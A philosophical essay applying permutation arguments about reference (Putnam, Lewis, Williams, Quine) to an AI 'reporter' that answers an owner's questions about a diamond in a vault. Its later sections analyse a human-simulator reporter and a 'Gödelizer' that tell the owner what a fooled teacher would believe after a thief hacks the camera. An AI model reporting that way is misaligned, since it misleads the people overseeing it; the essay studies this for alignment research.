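One-word answers are harder to dismiss. Williams adapts a case from Robert Stainton in which someone explains a seating plan by pointing at each chair and saying "the boss" or "Ada". The audience learns who sits where, although the speaker never utters a complete sentence. Similarly, the owner might ask "What is in the vault?" and the reporter might answer only "The diamond".

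If the answer "The diamond" is short for "The diamond is in the vault", the argument applies as before. Stainton denies that such remarks are always abbreviations, since a customer can open a conversation in a shop with "five red apples, please". The question remains open, but it matters little for the reporter, because the same names truthfully complete "… is in the vault" on both interpretations. "The diamond" is therefore the right answer on one interpretation exactly when it is right on the other.

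### Whether action needs the right objects

The owner wants to keep her diamond, not just to hear true sentences, so it can seem strange that answers about a glass copy and a street could protect a diamond in a vault.

Suppose the search produces three plans. The first locks the door and leaves the diamond in the vault, the second lets a thief replace the diamond with the copy, and the third lets him carry the diamond off in his bag. The owner asks of each plan whether the diamond will be in the vault afterwards, and rejects it if the answer is "no". The answers are "yes", "no" and "no" both with ordinary reference and after the double swap, so she locks the door in either case.

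The bolts and motors carry out a sequence of actions without interpreting any words, so the same plan has the same effect on the same diamond. If the owner ranks plans by the probability that the diamond will be safe, the ranking is the same too.

The double swap also leaves the effect of some commands unchanged. Suppose a machine obeys "Keep the diamond in the vault" by making the whole sentence "The diamond is in the vault" true. After the swap, "the diamond" refers to the copy and "the vault" refers to the street, but the permuted "is in" is true of that pair only if the diamond is in the vault. The machine therefore still has to keep the diamond there. The objection does succeed against a device that acts on the referent of a single word, such as a robot arm that fetches whatever "the diamond" refers to.

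### What the argument requires

The harmlessness argument therefore holds for a reassignment that meets three conditions:

1. **Every word changes together.** This includes words like "this" and "that". Williams notes that the permutation argument would allow "that", said while poking a ball, to refer to the Titanic. If such a word kept its usual referent while the names around it changed, nothing would guarantee the truth value of a sentence containing both.
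2. **The permutation is the same in every situation.** Otherwise the truth values within each situation may be right while the answer to "Has the diamond moved?" is wrong.
3. **Truth values agree for all sentences, including those that training never used.** Given the other two conditions, the theorem secures this, except for constructions such as "the owner believes that", which need an argument of their own. A perfect score in training can't supply one.

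## What happens when some words keep their reference

A *partial permutation* changes what some words refer to and leaves the others alone. Suppose the reporter's names refer to the wrong things, but its "is in" has its usual meaning. The permutation theorem doesn't cover this case, because its proof changes the predicates to match the names.

The answers can still be right when some words keep their reference. Suppose that, in a given situation, applying the permutation to the fixed words too would leave each fixed predicate with the same extension and each fixed name referring to the same object. The partial permutation then gives the same interpretation as the full one, so the theorem applies and every sentence keeps its truth value in that situation. Mathematicians call such a permutation an *automorphism* for the fixed vocabulary.

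"Is identical to", "everything" and "something" pass the test under any permutation, as the proof of the theorem showed. Lewis (1984) says in *Putnam's Paradox* that Putnam had no right to take the interpretation of the logical words for granted, though he allows that Putnam may only have been making a concession to his opponents. The assumption makes no difference to the argument from permutations.

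If every object has a name and the permutation applies to all the names, failing the test guarantees at least one wrong answer. Suppose the permutation p doesn't map the extension of "is in" onto itself. Then for some objects x and y, exactly one of the pairs (x, y) and (p(x), p(y)) belongs to that extension. The sentence with "is in" between the names of x and y is therefore true on one interpretation and false on the other. In a language with fewer names, there might be no sentence whose truth value differs between the two interpretations.

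### Two stones in one place

The earlier four-object vault example has the diamond (d), the glass copy (g), the vault (v) and the street (s). If the double swap applies to the four names but "is in" keeps its reference, "the diamond" refers to the copy and "the vault" refers to the street. The reporter then affirms "The diamond is in the vault" exactly when the copy is in the street.

This is a bad way to keep track of a diamond, but it works as long as the two stones are in different places.

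| Situation | Extension of "is in" | After the double swap | Correct answer: is (d, v) present? | Reporter's answer: is (g, s) present? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Diamond in the vault, copy in the street | (d, v), (g, s) | Same pairs | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Diamond in the street, copy in the vault | (d, s), (g, v) | Same pairs | No | No |
| 3. Both stones in the vault | (d, v), (g, v) | (g, s), (d, s) | Yes | No |
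| 4. Both stones in the street | (d, s), (g, s) | (g, v), (d, v) | No | Yes |

In Situation 3, the owner has locked both stones in the vault. The reporter finds no copy in the street, so it denies that the diamond is in the vault. In Situation 4, a thief has emptied the vault and dropped both stones in the street. The reporter finds the copy there, so it says that the diamond is in the vault. The first mistake might make the owner reject a safe plan, but the second could make her accept a plan that loses the diamond.

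Asking more questions about where the stones are wouldn't help her. In Situation 4 the reporter also says that the copy is in the vault and that neither stone is in the street. Its answers are consistent with one another because together they perfectly describe Situation 3. In Situation 3 its answers describe Situation 4.

A single correctly labelled answer from either of these situations would expose the error. By contrast, no situation can expose a full permutation. Together, the four situations would expose every permutation that moves any of the names while "is in" stays fixed. Of the 24 permutations, only the double swap and the one that moves nothing pass the test in Situations 1 and 2, and the double swap fails in Situations 3 and 4. Swapping only the two stones passes in Situations 3 and 4, because both stones are in the same place, but fails in Situations 1 and 2.

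A permutation can pass the test for far more words than "is in" if the world contains enough duplication. In *Radical Interpretation and the Permutation Principle*, Jackman considers an atom-for-atom duplicate of our universe, whose Earth he calls Earth-2, in which events unfold exactly as they do here. Suppose every name for a thing on Earth refers instead to that thing's counterpart on Earth-2. Even if "is in", "is hard" and all other such predicates keep their reference, no answer changes, because the duplicate diamond is in the duplicate vault exactly when the diamond is in the vault.

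In a less exotic case, a company runs two identical vaults with identical contents and sends the same commands to both. If the reporter for one vault used names that referred to the contents of the other, it would answer correctly until a thief visited only one vault.

### A word that arrives later

Suppose the reporter starts with a full permutation. The double swap applies to the four names and to "is in", so the reporter answers correctly in all four situations. Later it acquires the word "hard" with its ordinary extension, {d}. The permutation would turn {d} into {g}, so "hard" fails the test, and the permutation is now only partial.

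The reporter's words "the diamond" refer to a piece of glass, so it denies "The diamond is hard". It also affirms "The glass copy is hard". It makes both mistakes in every situation, including the two most familiar ones.

The reporter also gives wrong answers to questions that combine "hard" with older words. In Situation 2, where the thief has swapped the stones, the owner asks, "Is something hard in the vault?" In the reporter's permuted language, "the vault" refers to the street and "is in" is true of the diamond and the street, so it answers "yes", although the only hard thing is outside the vault. In Situation 1 it answers "no", although the diamond is in the vault. The reporter still answers the old question, "Is the diamond in the vault?", correctly in both situations, so a long record of correct answers is no evidence that it will use a new word safely.

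Whether a new word causes this trouble depends on how it gets its extension. Lewis describes a detective who introduces the name "Jack the Ripper" for whoever committed certain crimes. The name gets its referent from a description in existing words. If those words are all permuted, the description is true of the culprit's counterpart under the permutation, so the name refers to that counterpart. Likewise, if the owner defined "hard" as "made of the same material as the diamond", the reporter's new predicate would be true of the copy. The permutation would still be full, and the answers would be correct.

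So a new word can cause a problem only if it gets its extension without relying on the old words. Lewis points out that there must be a way for this to happen, because a description can pass on reference only if its own words already refer.

### Pointing, sensors and whole sentences

The owner might point at the stone in front of her and say "This is the diamond". If "this" refers to that stone and "the diamond" refers to the copy in the street, the sentence is false. A reporter that has learned to treat the sentence as true can't be using both of those references.

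Pointing isn't very precise, however. In *On Determining Reference*, Devitt (1997) asks why the name "Nana" refers to his late cat rather than to a part of her, and why "cat" refers to cats rather than to mammals. He calls this the qua-problem and doubts that a word's causal history alone can solve it. The owner may not need a complete solution, because she only has to distinguish the diamond from a piece of glass out in the street. Pointing does that well enough if "this" keeps its referent.

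Suppose a machine presses a needle into whatever is on the pedestal and lights a lamp if the needle leaves no mark. The reporter learns to say "Something hard is on the pedestal" when the lamp is on. A sensor like this might seem to be a more reliable way to attach the word "hard" to hard things.

Quine would disagree, because he held that a stimulation prompts a whole sentence, as the smell of hydrogen sulfide did for the mineralogists. The reporter likewise learns from the lamp when to affirm a whole sentence. It could affirm that sentence at all the right times even if "hard" were true of the copy, provided the reference of "is on" and "the pedestal" had changed to match.

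This reply works for a full permutation but not a partial one, as one of Quine's own examples shows. The sentence "A white cat is facing a dog and bristling" draws on four simpler observation sentences: "Cat", "White", "Dog-facing" and "Bristling". A person could learn to say each in response to the right stimulation. But joining them with "and" isn't enough, because all four could be true when the cat is black and the rug is white, while the longer sentence requires a single thing to be all four.

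Suppose "cat" becomes true of each cat's cosmic complement, which is everything in the cosmos except that cat, while "white" keeps its reference. People could still say "Cat" and "White" on the right occasions, but "Something is a white cat" would become false, because no such complement is white. So the reporter's answers to compound questions may be wrong even if it gets every simple sensor report right.

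### Reynolds on experience

According to Reynolds (1994), in *Proxy Functions and Inscrutability of Reference*, even a full permutation does not preserve the connections between sentences and experience. He uses a mapping that sends London to Mount Everest, Everest to the moon, the moon to London and everything else to itself. Under the new scheme, "London" refers to Everest, and "is foggy" is true of Everest if London is foggy. A translation that spells this out would read something like "The thing London is mapped to is such that the thing mapped to it is foggy".

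That translation has the same truth value as "London is foggy". But if Reynolds could see fog in London and had convincing evidence that Everest had never existed, he would still agree that London was foggy. He would no longer agree to the spelled-out translation, because he would think its subject referred to nothing. Since different experiences would lead him to accept each sentence, the ordinary translation is better by Quine's own standards for translation.

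Choosing a mapping that makes the two sentences equivalent in every possible world doesn't help, because someone who stopped believing in Everest would also stop believing in the equivalence. A more promising repair maps London to Everest if Everest exists and to London if it doesn't. Reynolds grants for the sake of argument that something like this might work, but objects that the spelled-out translation would still support extra inferences, such as that there is something to which London is mapped. This second objection is weaker because, as he acknowledges, the translation would support extra inferences even if the mapping sent everything to itself, and then no word would have changed its referent.

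Quine could reply that he leaves every sentence as it was, so no one ever has to agree to the spelled-out version. Reynolds thinks that isn't enough, because Quine is trying to show that the evidence supports both schemes of reference equally well, and that evidence is evidence for translations. Reynolds may be right, but he is objecting to an argument for the inscrutability of reference, which the harmlessness argument doesn't need, since the owner hears "The diamond is in the vault" and not a description of a mapping.

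His example has a rough counterpart among partial permutations. Suppose the thief melts down the glass copy, and the reporter's "is present" keeps its reference while the double swap applies to its names. The diamond, the vault and the street are present, but the permutation maps these to the copy, the street and the vault, so "is present" fails the test. Asked whether the diamond is present, the reporter says "no", because its "the diamond" refers to the melted copy.

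Richard (1997, *Canadian Journal of Philosophy*) appeals to a different kind of evidence. People may typically accept a certain sentence because they have heard a duck quack, and he thinks we can observe this as easily as we can observe that a duck's quacking made a goose honk. He argues that if this counts as a semantic fact about the sentence, the permutation argument has a false premise. If only facts about truth and reference count as semantic, the argument is invalid, because other facts can still be grounds for criticising a semantic theory.

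Quine's point about whole sentences applies here too. The quack explains why someone accepts a sentence, but it doesn't follow that the word "duck" refers to ducks. That conclusion would require a further principle connecting what a word refers to with what causes people to use it.

### Whether a causal constraint is "just more theory"

Causal theories of reference supply such a principle. On these theories, "cat" refers to cats because the word has an appropriate causal connection with them. Putnam (1977), in *Realism and Reason*, thought this didn't help, because how "causes" could refer to one particular relation is just as puzzling as how "cat" could refer to cats. His opponents call this the "just more theory" reply.

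The vault model can illustrate the reply if the reporter's word "diamond" is added to the domain as a fifth object (w), along with the predicate "is caused by". Suppose the word came into use through contact with the diamond, so that the predicate's extension is {(w, d)}. To settle the word's reference, the owner requires one more sentence to be true: "The word 'diamond' is caused by the diamond."

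If we apply the double swap to every name and predicate but leave w in place, the extension of "is caused by" becomes {(w, g)}. "The diamond" now refers to g, so the added sentence is still true and rules out nothing. By the permutation theorem, the same holds for any other sentence she adds.

Lewis answers that the constraint applies to the interpretation itself, not to the truth of a sentence about causes. The interpretation must conform to the causal facts, so that a word refers to whatever stands in the right causal relation to it. The permuted interpretation makes the owner's sentence true but breaks this constraint, because it assigns the copy to a word that the diamond caused. In effect, Lewis holds "is caused by" fixed at {(w, d)}, and the double swap is not an automorphism for that relation.

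A sceptic will ask how the words "is caused by" got their reference. If the defender of the constraint repeats his answer, he seems to beg the question, and any new answer invites the same challenge. Lewis follows Devitt in arguing that the defender can lose this debate and still be right, because the constraint he describes may be what gives his words their reference. Lewis thinks Putnam's reply is tempting for a deeper reason, which is that people may suppose they decide how their words refer. If they did, any constraint would be one more thing they had said. He concludes that speakers do not simply decide how reference works.

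The distinction between obeying a constraint and making a statement of that constraint true seems sound. It shows that causes could settle reference, but not that they do. Lewis himself preferred a constraint that favours natural classes as referents, and Devitt admits that nobody has worked out the details of a causal theory.

Putnam also tried to show that we can't use causes to distinguish cats from the cats\* of his cherry example. According to Devitt, Putnam claimed that "A cat is on a mat" and "A cat\* is on a mat\*" describe the same event, so anything caused by one is caused by the other. Devitt finds this hard to accept, and argues that it wouldn't be enough even if it were true, because cats and cherries would still have different effects, and a causal theory of what "cat" refers to is about cats, not whole events.

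Fixing the reference of even one word can make a theory false when it could otherwise be true. In another paper called *Putnam's Paradox*, Bas van Fraassen imagines a language whose only nonlogical word is "water". A theory in this language implies that infinitely many things are water and infinitely many are not. The theory could be true if "water" were true of the even numbers, but it is false if "water" refers to water and the universe contains only finitely many water molecules. Putnam's argument that an ideal theory couldn't be false therefore depends on the reference of "water" being open.

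If Putnam is right that causal words are open to reinterpretation like any others, a full permutation can include them, and the answers the vault's owner gets are safe. They are also safe if causes give every word its ordinary reference, because then nothing is permuted. She should worry only if something fixes the reference of some words and leaves the others permuted.

Lewis's own view of reference doesn't produce that dangerous mixture, even though he thinks causes fix what some words refer to and descriptions fix what others refer to. A description made up of words with their ordinary reference picks out an ordinary object, so the words it introduces are not permuted either.

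She is protected because the words match one another. Richard makes a similar point about conversation. It can be settled that you and I use "Jones" to refer to the same thing even when it is unsettled what that thing is. He thinks I can understand you in that case.

### Acting on the referent

Causal connections are so common that the word "cat" has some with dogs as well. Devitt therefore thinks it isn't enough to say that causes determine reference, because someone could invent a rival causal theory on which "cat" refers to dogs. He answers that ordinary reference has a special role in explaining what people do. Suppose a woman is with the cat Nana and has a thought that we would ordinarily interpret as "I love that cat". This interpretation helps explain why she then strokes Nana, but an interpretation on which the thought is about dogs does not. Similarly, if she acts on a true belief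 that a certain action will get her something, she gets what her word ordinarily refers to, but she may not get what it refers to on a permuted interpretation.

Jackman makes a related point with the example of a man who walks into a room, sees a cat on a mat and says so. If we interpret him as talking about the cat on Earth-2, his remark is odd. We could add that he has just formed a belief about that cat, but then the belief is odd. If we also say that he sees that cat, we can't explain how. Davidson responded that causal relations can be permuted too. Jackman replies that a permuted notion of cause is acceptable only if it still lets us make sense of people, and he thinks it doesn't.

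The robot arm fetches whatever the reporter's words "the diamond" refer to. If the double swap applies to the names and the owner types "Fetch the diamond", the arm brings her the glass copy. Reinterpreting "fetch" doesn't change which object she receives.

If the arm brings the diamond, someone could still say that "the diamond" refers to the copy and that "fetch" means bringing whatever the double swap pairs with the referent. That would be another full permutation, which wouldn't harm her. But if the arm brings glass, she has found a permutation that she might not have found by asking questions. In Situation 1, where "is in" is fixed and the names are permuted, the reporter correctly answers every question about where the stones are, but the arm still brings her the wrong stone.

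## What happens when the permutation changes between situations

A *situation-varying permutation* changes what every word refers to, as a full permutation does, but the change differs between situations or times. Putnam's proof for possible worlds allows this, but covers only sentences that describe one world at a time, not sentences about the same object in different worlds.

Putnam's "cat\*" shows the same difference. It is true of cherries in the actual world, but of cats in a world with a cat on a mat and no cherry on a tree. Suppose at least one cat would still have been on its mat if people had picked every cherry. Then the sentence "Some cat would still have been a cat if people had picked every cherry" is true, because an actual cat would still be a cat in that world. If "cat" meant cat\*, the sentence would be false, because it would require an actual cherry to be a cat in that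 world, and no cherry would be.

### Two stones on two days

Suppose a diamond, stone a, was on the pedestal yesterday. Overnight a thief took it and left stone b, a cheaper diamond of the same size. The reporter's words referred to their usual objects yesterday, but today a permutation swaps a with b.

| | Yesterday | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Stone actually on the pedestal | a | b |
| Permutation | None | Swap a with b |
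| "Is on the pedestal" is true of | a | a |
| "Is a diamond" is true of | a and b | a and b |
| Answer to "Is a diamond on the pedestal?" | Yes (correct) | Yes (correct) |

The answers would also be correct if b were glass. Under today's permutation, "is a diamond" would then be true only of b and "is on the pedestal" only of a, so the reporter would correctly say that no diamond is on the pedestal.

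The owner then asks, "Is the stone there now the one that was there yesterday?" On the reporter's interpretation, a is there now and was there yesterday, so it answers "yes". It also denies that either stone has moved. If the thief had stayed away, stone a would have been on the pedestal both days, but the reporter's "there" would have been true of a yesterday and b today. The reporter would then have made the opposite mistake, reporting an exchange that never happened.

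A constant permutation avoids both mistakes. Let p be yesterday's permutation and q today's, and suppose x was on the pedestal yesterday and y is there today. The reporter compares p(x) with q(y). If p and q are the same, p(x) and p(y) are the same object exactly when x and y are, because a permutation is one-to-one. If p and q differ, they map some object to two different objects, and if that object stays on the pedestal, the reporter will say it has been replaced.

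The same reasoning applies to possible worlds. In *The price of inscrutability*, Williams (2008) proves that a constant permutation preserves the meanings of whole sentences in a much richer language, with tenses, adverbs and words like "possibly". A sentence's meaning in this language is a rule that gives the sentence's truth value for each combination of world, time, place and so on.

The proof keeps sentence meanings the same, permutes what the names refer to, and adjusts the meanings of the remaining words to fit. For example, "runs" ordinarily combines with the meaning of "Asa" to give the meaning of "Asa runs". The new meaning of "runs" combines with the permuted meaning of "Asa" to give the same result.

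This also covers "the owner believes that", if the truth of a belief report depends only on the situations in which the sentence after "that" would be true. The proof doesn't apply to theories on which a sentence expresses something that contains the things its words refer to.

A constant permutation can make a name refer to something that doesn't exist in the situation under discussion, as when "the diamond" referred to a melted copy. The philosopher Vann McGee counted this against permutation arguments. Williams doesn't think it is a real difficulty, since people refer to Beethoven although he no longer exists. The alternative is to permute only the objects that exist in each situation, but then a name can refer to different things in different situations.

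### What "still" asks

After an election, "Does the president still live in the White House?" could be about whoever is president now or about the person who has just lost. "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" is similarly ambiguous. The owner may want to know whether a diamond was there yesterday and one is there today. The reporter answers this correctly because it can treat each day separately. But if she wants to know whether yesterday's stone is there today, it wrongly says "yes" after a theft. This second kind of question includes the one from Christiano and colleagues about whether a chair is the one someone was sitting on a minute ago.

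Naming the stones helps only if the question is worded carefully. Suppose the owner calls stone a "Alpha" and stone b "Beta", then asks whether Alpha was on the pedestal yesterday and whether Alpha is on the pedestal today. If the reporter interprets each part of the question by the permutation for the day it asks about, it correctly answers "yes" and "no".

But suppose she asks, "Is Alpha something that was on the pedestal yesterday?" The reporter may look up today's referent of "Alpha", which is b, check whether b was there yesterday, and wrongly answer "no". With ordinary names this difference in wording wouldn't matter, because "Alpha" would refer to the same stone on both days.

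The same mistake can occur when the owner compares plans. One plan locks the door, so a stays on the pedestal. A cheaper plan leaves the door open, and a thief replaces a with b. Suppose the reporter's words have their ordinary reference when it describes the first plan's outcome, but the swap applies when it describes the second's. The reporter correctly says that a diamond would be on the pedestal under either plan. But it wrongly answers "yes" when asked whether the same stone would be there under both, so the owner may choose the cheaper plan.

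### Following an object from one situation to another

All these wrong answers depend on an assumption about how the reporter follows an object from one situation to another. Williams illustrates McGee's version of the problem with the sentence "There is something that is Peter and which is possibly a raspberry". Peter is a man, so the sentence is presumably false.

Suppose a reinterpretation changes nothing in the actual world but makes "is a raspberry" true of Peter in some other world. In standard logic, a variable stands for the same object in every world. The variable here stands for Peter in both worlds, so the sentence becomes true.

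Williams replies that the variable can change its reference too. In each world, it can stand for whatever that world's permutation pairs with the object originally assigned to it. In the other world it stands for Peter's partner under the permutation, and "is a raspberry" is true of the partner only if Peter is a raspberry there, so the sentence is false again. Williams knows of no argument that a variable must stand for the same object in every world.

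The same repair works for the pedestal. When the reporter carries yesterday's stone over to today, it replaces a with a's partner, b. Today the reporter's word "there" is true of a, not b, so the reporter correctly denies that yesterday's stone is there now.

The reporter can still answer correctly when the permutation changes from day to day, if its way of following objects changes to match. Errors occur when the names and predicates change but the way of following objects stays fixed. The changing permutation is then harmful for much the same reason as a partial one.

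### Writing the times into the language

One reply is that the permutation can't change in a language with explicit times. Such a language has one timeless relation, "is on the pedestal at", instead of a predicate "is on the pedestal" that gets a new extension each day. The language's domain contains both stones and both days, and the relation's extension is {(a, yesterday), (b, today)}. Since this is the only extension, there is only one permutation to apply.

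This does rule out the reporter's mistake. To call the two stones the same, the reporter would need the extension {(a, yesterday), (a, today)}. No permutation produces that from the original, because a permutation never maps two stones to one. The mistake would also change the sentence "Some stone is on the pedestal on both days" from false to true.

However, the reply depends on what the domain contains. Suppose it contains momentary stages of stones instead of lasting stones: a-yesterday, a-today, b-yesterday and b-today. A single timeless permutation can then swap a-today with b-today and leave the other two alone, which has the same effect as the permutation of lasting stones that changed from day to day.

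Before the permutation, "is on the pedestal" was true of a-yesterday and b-today. After it, the predicate is true of a-yesterday and a-today. Whether the reporter answers correctly depends on whether the permutation also applies to "is a stage of the same stone as". If it does, that predicate relates a-yesterday to b-today, and the reporter correctly says that the stone has changed. If the predicate keeps its ordinary extension, the reporter wrongly says that the stone is the same.

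So making times explicit solves the problem for a language about lasting objects, but it may not for a reporter attached to a predictor that represents only momentary states. Such a reporter has to define "the same stone" in terms of those states.

### Reasoning that takes time

In the pedestal example, the permutation depends on the day a sentence is about. It could instead depend on when someone utters the sentence. Williams builds such an interpretation from two full permutations. "Billy" always refers to the Taj Mahal under one and to the Great Wall of China under the other. He divides all possible occasions of speaking into two groups and uses one permutation for each. "Billy" might then refer to the Taj Mahal when he writes it and to the Great Wall when someone reads it. Each sentence still has its usual truth conditions on every occasion, because both permutations preserve the truth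 conditions of whole sentences.

This kind of change doesn't cause the mistake about the pedestal. If the owner asks her question today, today's swap applies to all of it, including the part about yesterday. The reporter's "there now" is true of a and its "there yesterday" is true of b, so it correctly answers "no". Explicit times don't prevent this kind of change, because a sentence about a particular date can still be said on different occasions.

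Williams argues that it nevertheless undermines our account of reasoning. People usually state a premise before they draw a conclusion from it. On a standard definition from the philosopher David Kaplan, an argument is valid if its conclusion is true on every occasion when its premises are true. This definition compares premises and conclusion on the same occasion, so "Jim walks, so Jim walks" is valid. But if "walks" meant walking when someone stated the premise and skydiving when they drew the conclusion, they could reason from a true premise to a false conclusion.

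According to Williams, reasoning is therefore acceptable only if it has a valid form and its words keep the same meaning throughout. This implies that the words' extensions stay the same, a requirement he calls *stability*.

He uses stability to argue against the inscrutability of reference. Suppose the only constraint on what words refer to is that whole sentences get the right meanings. Then nothing rules out his shifting interpretation, and no fact settles whether any word kept its reference from premise to conclusion. So no argument is definitely in good standing, not even "Annie is female; Jen is female; so Annie and Jen are female". He considers this unacceptable.

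The argument needs the interpretation that shifts between situations, because even if it is unsettled what "Billy" refers to, it could be settled that "Billy" refers to the same thing every time.

Changing the permutation seems to do less harm to someone who only wants true conclusions. In the skydiving example, "walks" changes by itself, so the whole sentence changes meaning. When all the words change together, the sentence keeps its truth conditions, and a valid argument with true premises still has a true conclusion.

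Williams's own explanation of why good reasoning preserves truth seems to need only that whole sentences keep the same truth conditions from one occasion to the next. If the premises are true when someone states them, validity guarantees that the conclusion would be true if he uttered it then. If the conclusion has the same truth conditions when he utters it later, it will still be true. A defender of inscrutability could therefore require sentences to keep their truth conditions without requiring words to keep their referents. But she would have to give up the usual explanation of why sentences keep their meanings, which is that their words keep theirs.

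### Conclusions drawn from several answers

Suppose the reporter says at nine o'clock, "Alpha was in the vault at midnight." At ten, when all its words refer to different things than before, it says, "Everything in the vault at midnight belongs to the owner." The owner concludes that Alpha belongs to her. Both answers are true as she understands them, and she reasons in her own language, so her conclusion is also true.

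Timothy Williamson proposed assessing arguments by the beliefs a person holds at one time, to avoid the problem of changing occasions. Williams objects that this leaves out spoken and written arguments, but the proposal fits the owner's situation well, since she holds both beliefs when she draws her conclusion.

The owner still has to keep track of words like "now". Williamson and John Campbell also considered assessing a whole argument as though it took place on one occasion. Williams gives a counterexample in which someone says, "This very second is an even number of seconds after t", and repeats it a second later. The repetition follows from the original on any single occasion, but one of the two statements he made is false. Similarly, if the reporter says at nine that the diamond is on the pedestal now and at ten that a thief is at the pedestal now, the owner can't conclude that the thief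 has found the diamond.

A follow-up question can go wrong even if she keeps track of the time. Suppose a is a diamond, b is glass and a is on the pedestal. She asks, "Is there a stone on the pedestal?" The reporter's words refer to what they ordinarily do, and it answers "yes". The swap then takes effect, and she asks, "Is it a diamond?" If "it" still refers to a, the reporter wrongly answers "no", because its word "diamond" now applies to b instead of a. She would get the right answer by asking, "Is the stone on the pedestal a diamond?", because the swap would then apply to the whole question.

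Complete sentences also help the owner detect the theft in the two-day example. The reporter answers "Alpha" when asked which stone was on the pedestal yesterday, and correctly answers "Beta" when asked which is there today. The owner can work out that someone has exchanged the stones, even though the reporter tells her that the stone is the same. The contradiction also shows her that something is wrong with the reporter. If she had no names for the stones and couldn't tell them apart, its answers about each day wouldn't reveal the theft, because a diamond on the pedestal on both days might not be the same diamond.

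## When interpretations agree only on the training questions

The harmlessness argument's third condition is that two interpretations agree on the truth value of every sentence. Training can establish at most *training agreement*, meaning that the interpretations agree on the questions used in training. They may still disagree about any question whose answer doesn't follow logically from the training answers.

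Suppose that on any night, the diamond and the glass copy can each be in the vault or in the street. For each of seven nights, the owner asks "Is the diamond in the vault?" and "Is the copy in the vault?" These fourteen questions are *logically independent*, meaning that every combination of answers is possible. People can check where the stones are on the first five nights, so training settles ten answers. The other four could be "yes" or "no" in any combination, which leaves 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 patterns, fifteen of which contain at least one mistake.

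On the sixth night, the diamond is in the vault and the copy is in the street. On the seventh night, a thief swaps them and hacks the camera, so the footage looks the same as it did the night before.

| Reporter | First five nights | Sixth night: diamond in vault? Copy in vault? | Seventh night: diamond in vault? Copy in vault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator, ordinary reference | All correct | Yes, no | No, yes |
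| Direct translator, any other full permutation | All correct | Yes, no | No, yes |
| Human simulator | All correct | Yes, no | Yes, no |
| Reporter that uses "in the vault" for "in the street" from the sixth night on | All correct | No, yes | Yes, no |

The second row covers 23 interpretations. If the permutation could also change from night to night, there would be 24⁷, or more than four billion, ways to reinterpret the words over the week. Each question is about a single night, so all of these interpretations would still give the fourteen correct answers. The number of rival interpretations is therefore a poor measure of the danger to the owner, who only needs to worry if the interpretations produce more than one pattern of answers.

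Training does settle some questions that nobody asked. For example, an interpretation that makes "The diamond is in the vault" true also makes "Something is in the vault" true, because the second follows from the first. But each independent question that training settles only halves the number of remaining patterns, while each new night multiplies that number by four.

Van Fraassen describes a larger gap of the same kind. Suppose we treat "water" as a foreign word and know only the finitely many sentences in which speakers have classified something as water or not water. If the world contains infinitely many things, infinitely many remain unclassified, and an interpretation can count each of them either way.

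### Training as a search for an interpretation

The forum post mentioned at the start explains how a reporter might arrive at a wrong pattern without lying. Its author assumes that training produces only honest translators. Such a reporter looks up what the words of a possible answer refer to inside the predictor, and affirms the answer if it is true in the predictor's picture.

On this account, the predictor's network is the domain, and the reporter learns a dictionary that maps names and predicates to parts of it. Human teachers supply a list of answers, and training adjusts the dictionary to make as many of them true as possible. The intended dictionary maps "diamond" to the predictor's representation of diamonds, but a *scrambled* one might map it to the representation of eggs. A translator between two human languages can learn from phrases that other people have already translated. No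 such translations exist for the predictor's representations, so all the feedback comes from the teachers.

The post's author expects more scrambled dictionaries to fit as the predictor grows relative to the list of answers. Some would fit because of an *isomorphism*, a one-to-one match between two structures. For example, a model of the solar system with its labels removed could pass for a model of an atom. Others would fit because of a correlation that happened to hold in the training data.

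Only some scrambled dictionaries are permutations of the intended one, though the paper describes them all that way. If a dictionary swaps the diamond with a box of eggs and changes every predicate to match, it is a full permutation, so the owner gets correct answers about her diamond.

Suppose that only the names change, and that in every training example the diamond and the eggs were both in the vault or both outside it. The reporter answers the training questions about the diamond's location correctly by checking on the eggs. When a thief takes the diamond and leaves the eggs, the reporter says that the diamond is still there. This is a partial permutation, and one training example in which the diamond and the eggs were apart would have exposed it. The author accepts that more data usually breaks correlations like this one, and that few things in the physical world match each other exactly.

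The post also warns that training will drop the intended dictionary if a scrambled one makes more of the teachers' answers true. This can happen only if the intended dictionary makes some of their answers false, as it would if they had mislabelled an example. A full permutation makes exactly the same sentences true as the intended dictionary, so it can never fit the teachers' answers better, and the warning applies only to other scrambled dictionaries.

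One such dictionary uses the predictor's knowledge of people. A predictor that must anticipate what the owner will do may well represent what she believes. The reporter could then map "is in" to the pairs of objects for which she believes the first is in the second. On the seventh night she believes the diamond is in the vault, so the reporter answers that it is. The post's author calls such a reporter a second-hand simulator. It translates faithfully by its own dictionary, and it gives the same answers as a human simulator.

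It also shows that a human simulator can be a rival interpretation of whole sentences. Under this interpretation, "The diamond is in the vault" means that the owner believes it is there. No full permutation could give the sentence this meaning, because all 24 make it false when the diamond is in the street and the copy is in the vault.

### Interpretations made to order

According to the post, a more worrying kind of reporter is the *Gödelizer*, named after Kurt Gödel. It first works out what the teacher would answer and then constructs an interpretation under which that answer is true.

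On the seventh night, the diamond (d) is in the street (s) and the copy (g) is in the vault (v), so the extension of "is in" is {(d, s), (g, v)}. The owner asks whether the diamond is in the vault. The Gödelizer works out that a teacher who had seen the footage would say "yes". It lets "the diamond" refer to the copy. Since (g, v) belongs to the extension, "yes" is true on that interpretation.

She then asks whether the diamond is hard. The teacher would say "yes" again, but only the diamond is hard, so this time the Gödelizer takes "the diamond" to refer to the diamond. When she asks whether something hard is in the vault, it takes "the vault" to refer to the street. Each answer is true under the interpretation made for that question, and together the answers describe the scene that the hacked camera shows.

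A Gödelizer therefore works in the opposite direction from a full permutation, which preserves the truth values that sentences already have. The Gödelizer starts with a chosen answer and changes the referents until that answer is true. It can use a different dictionary for every question. The dictionaries don't affect what it tells the owner, so she would hear the same answers from a human simulator that had no dictionary.

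The author acknowledges that constructing an interpretation after working out the answer looks like wasted effort. He suggests that a network might learn to construct suitable interpretations without explicitly modelling the teacher, but he presents this as something to investigate and gives no evidence that it happens.

He cites Gödel's completeness theorem as proof that the construction is possible. The theorem covers first-order logic, the logic of names, predicates, "not", "and" and "something", and guarantees that if no contradiction follows from a set of sentences, some interpretation makes them all true. In the vault example, the ten training answers are consistent with every pattern of answers for the last two nights. So the theorem guarantees an interpretation for the correct pattern and one for each of the fifteen incorrect patterns, but it gives no reason to prefer any of them.

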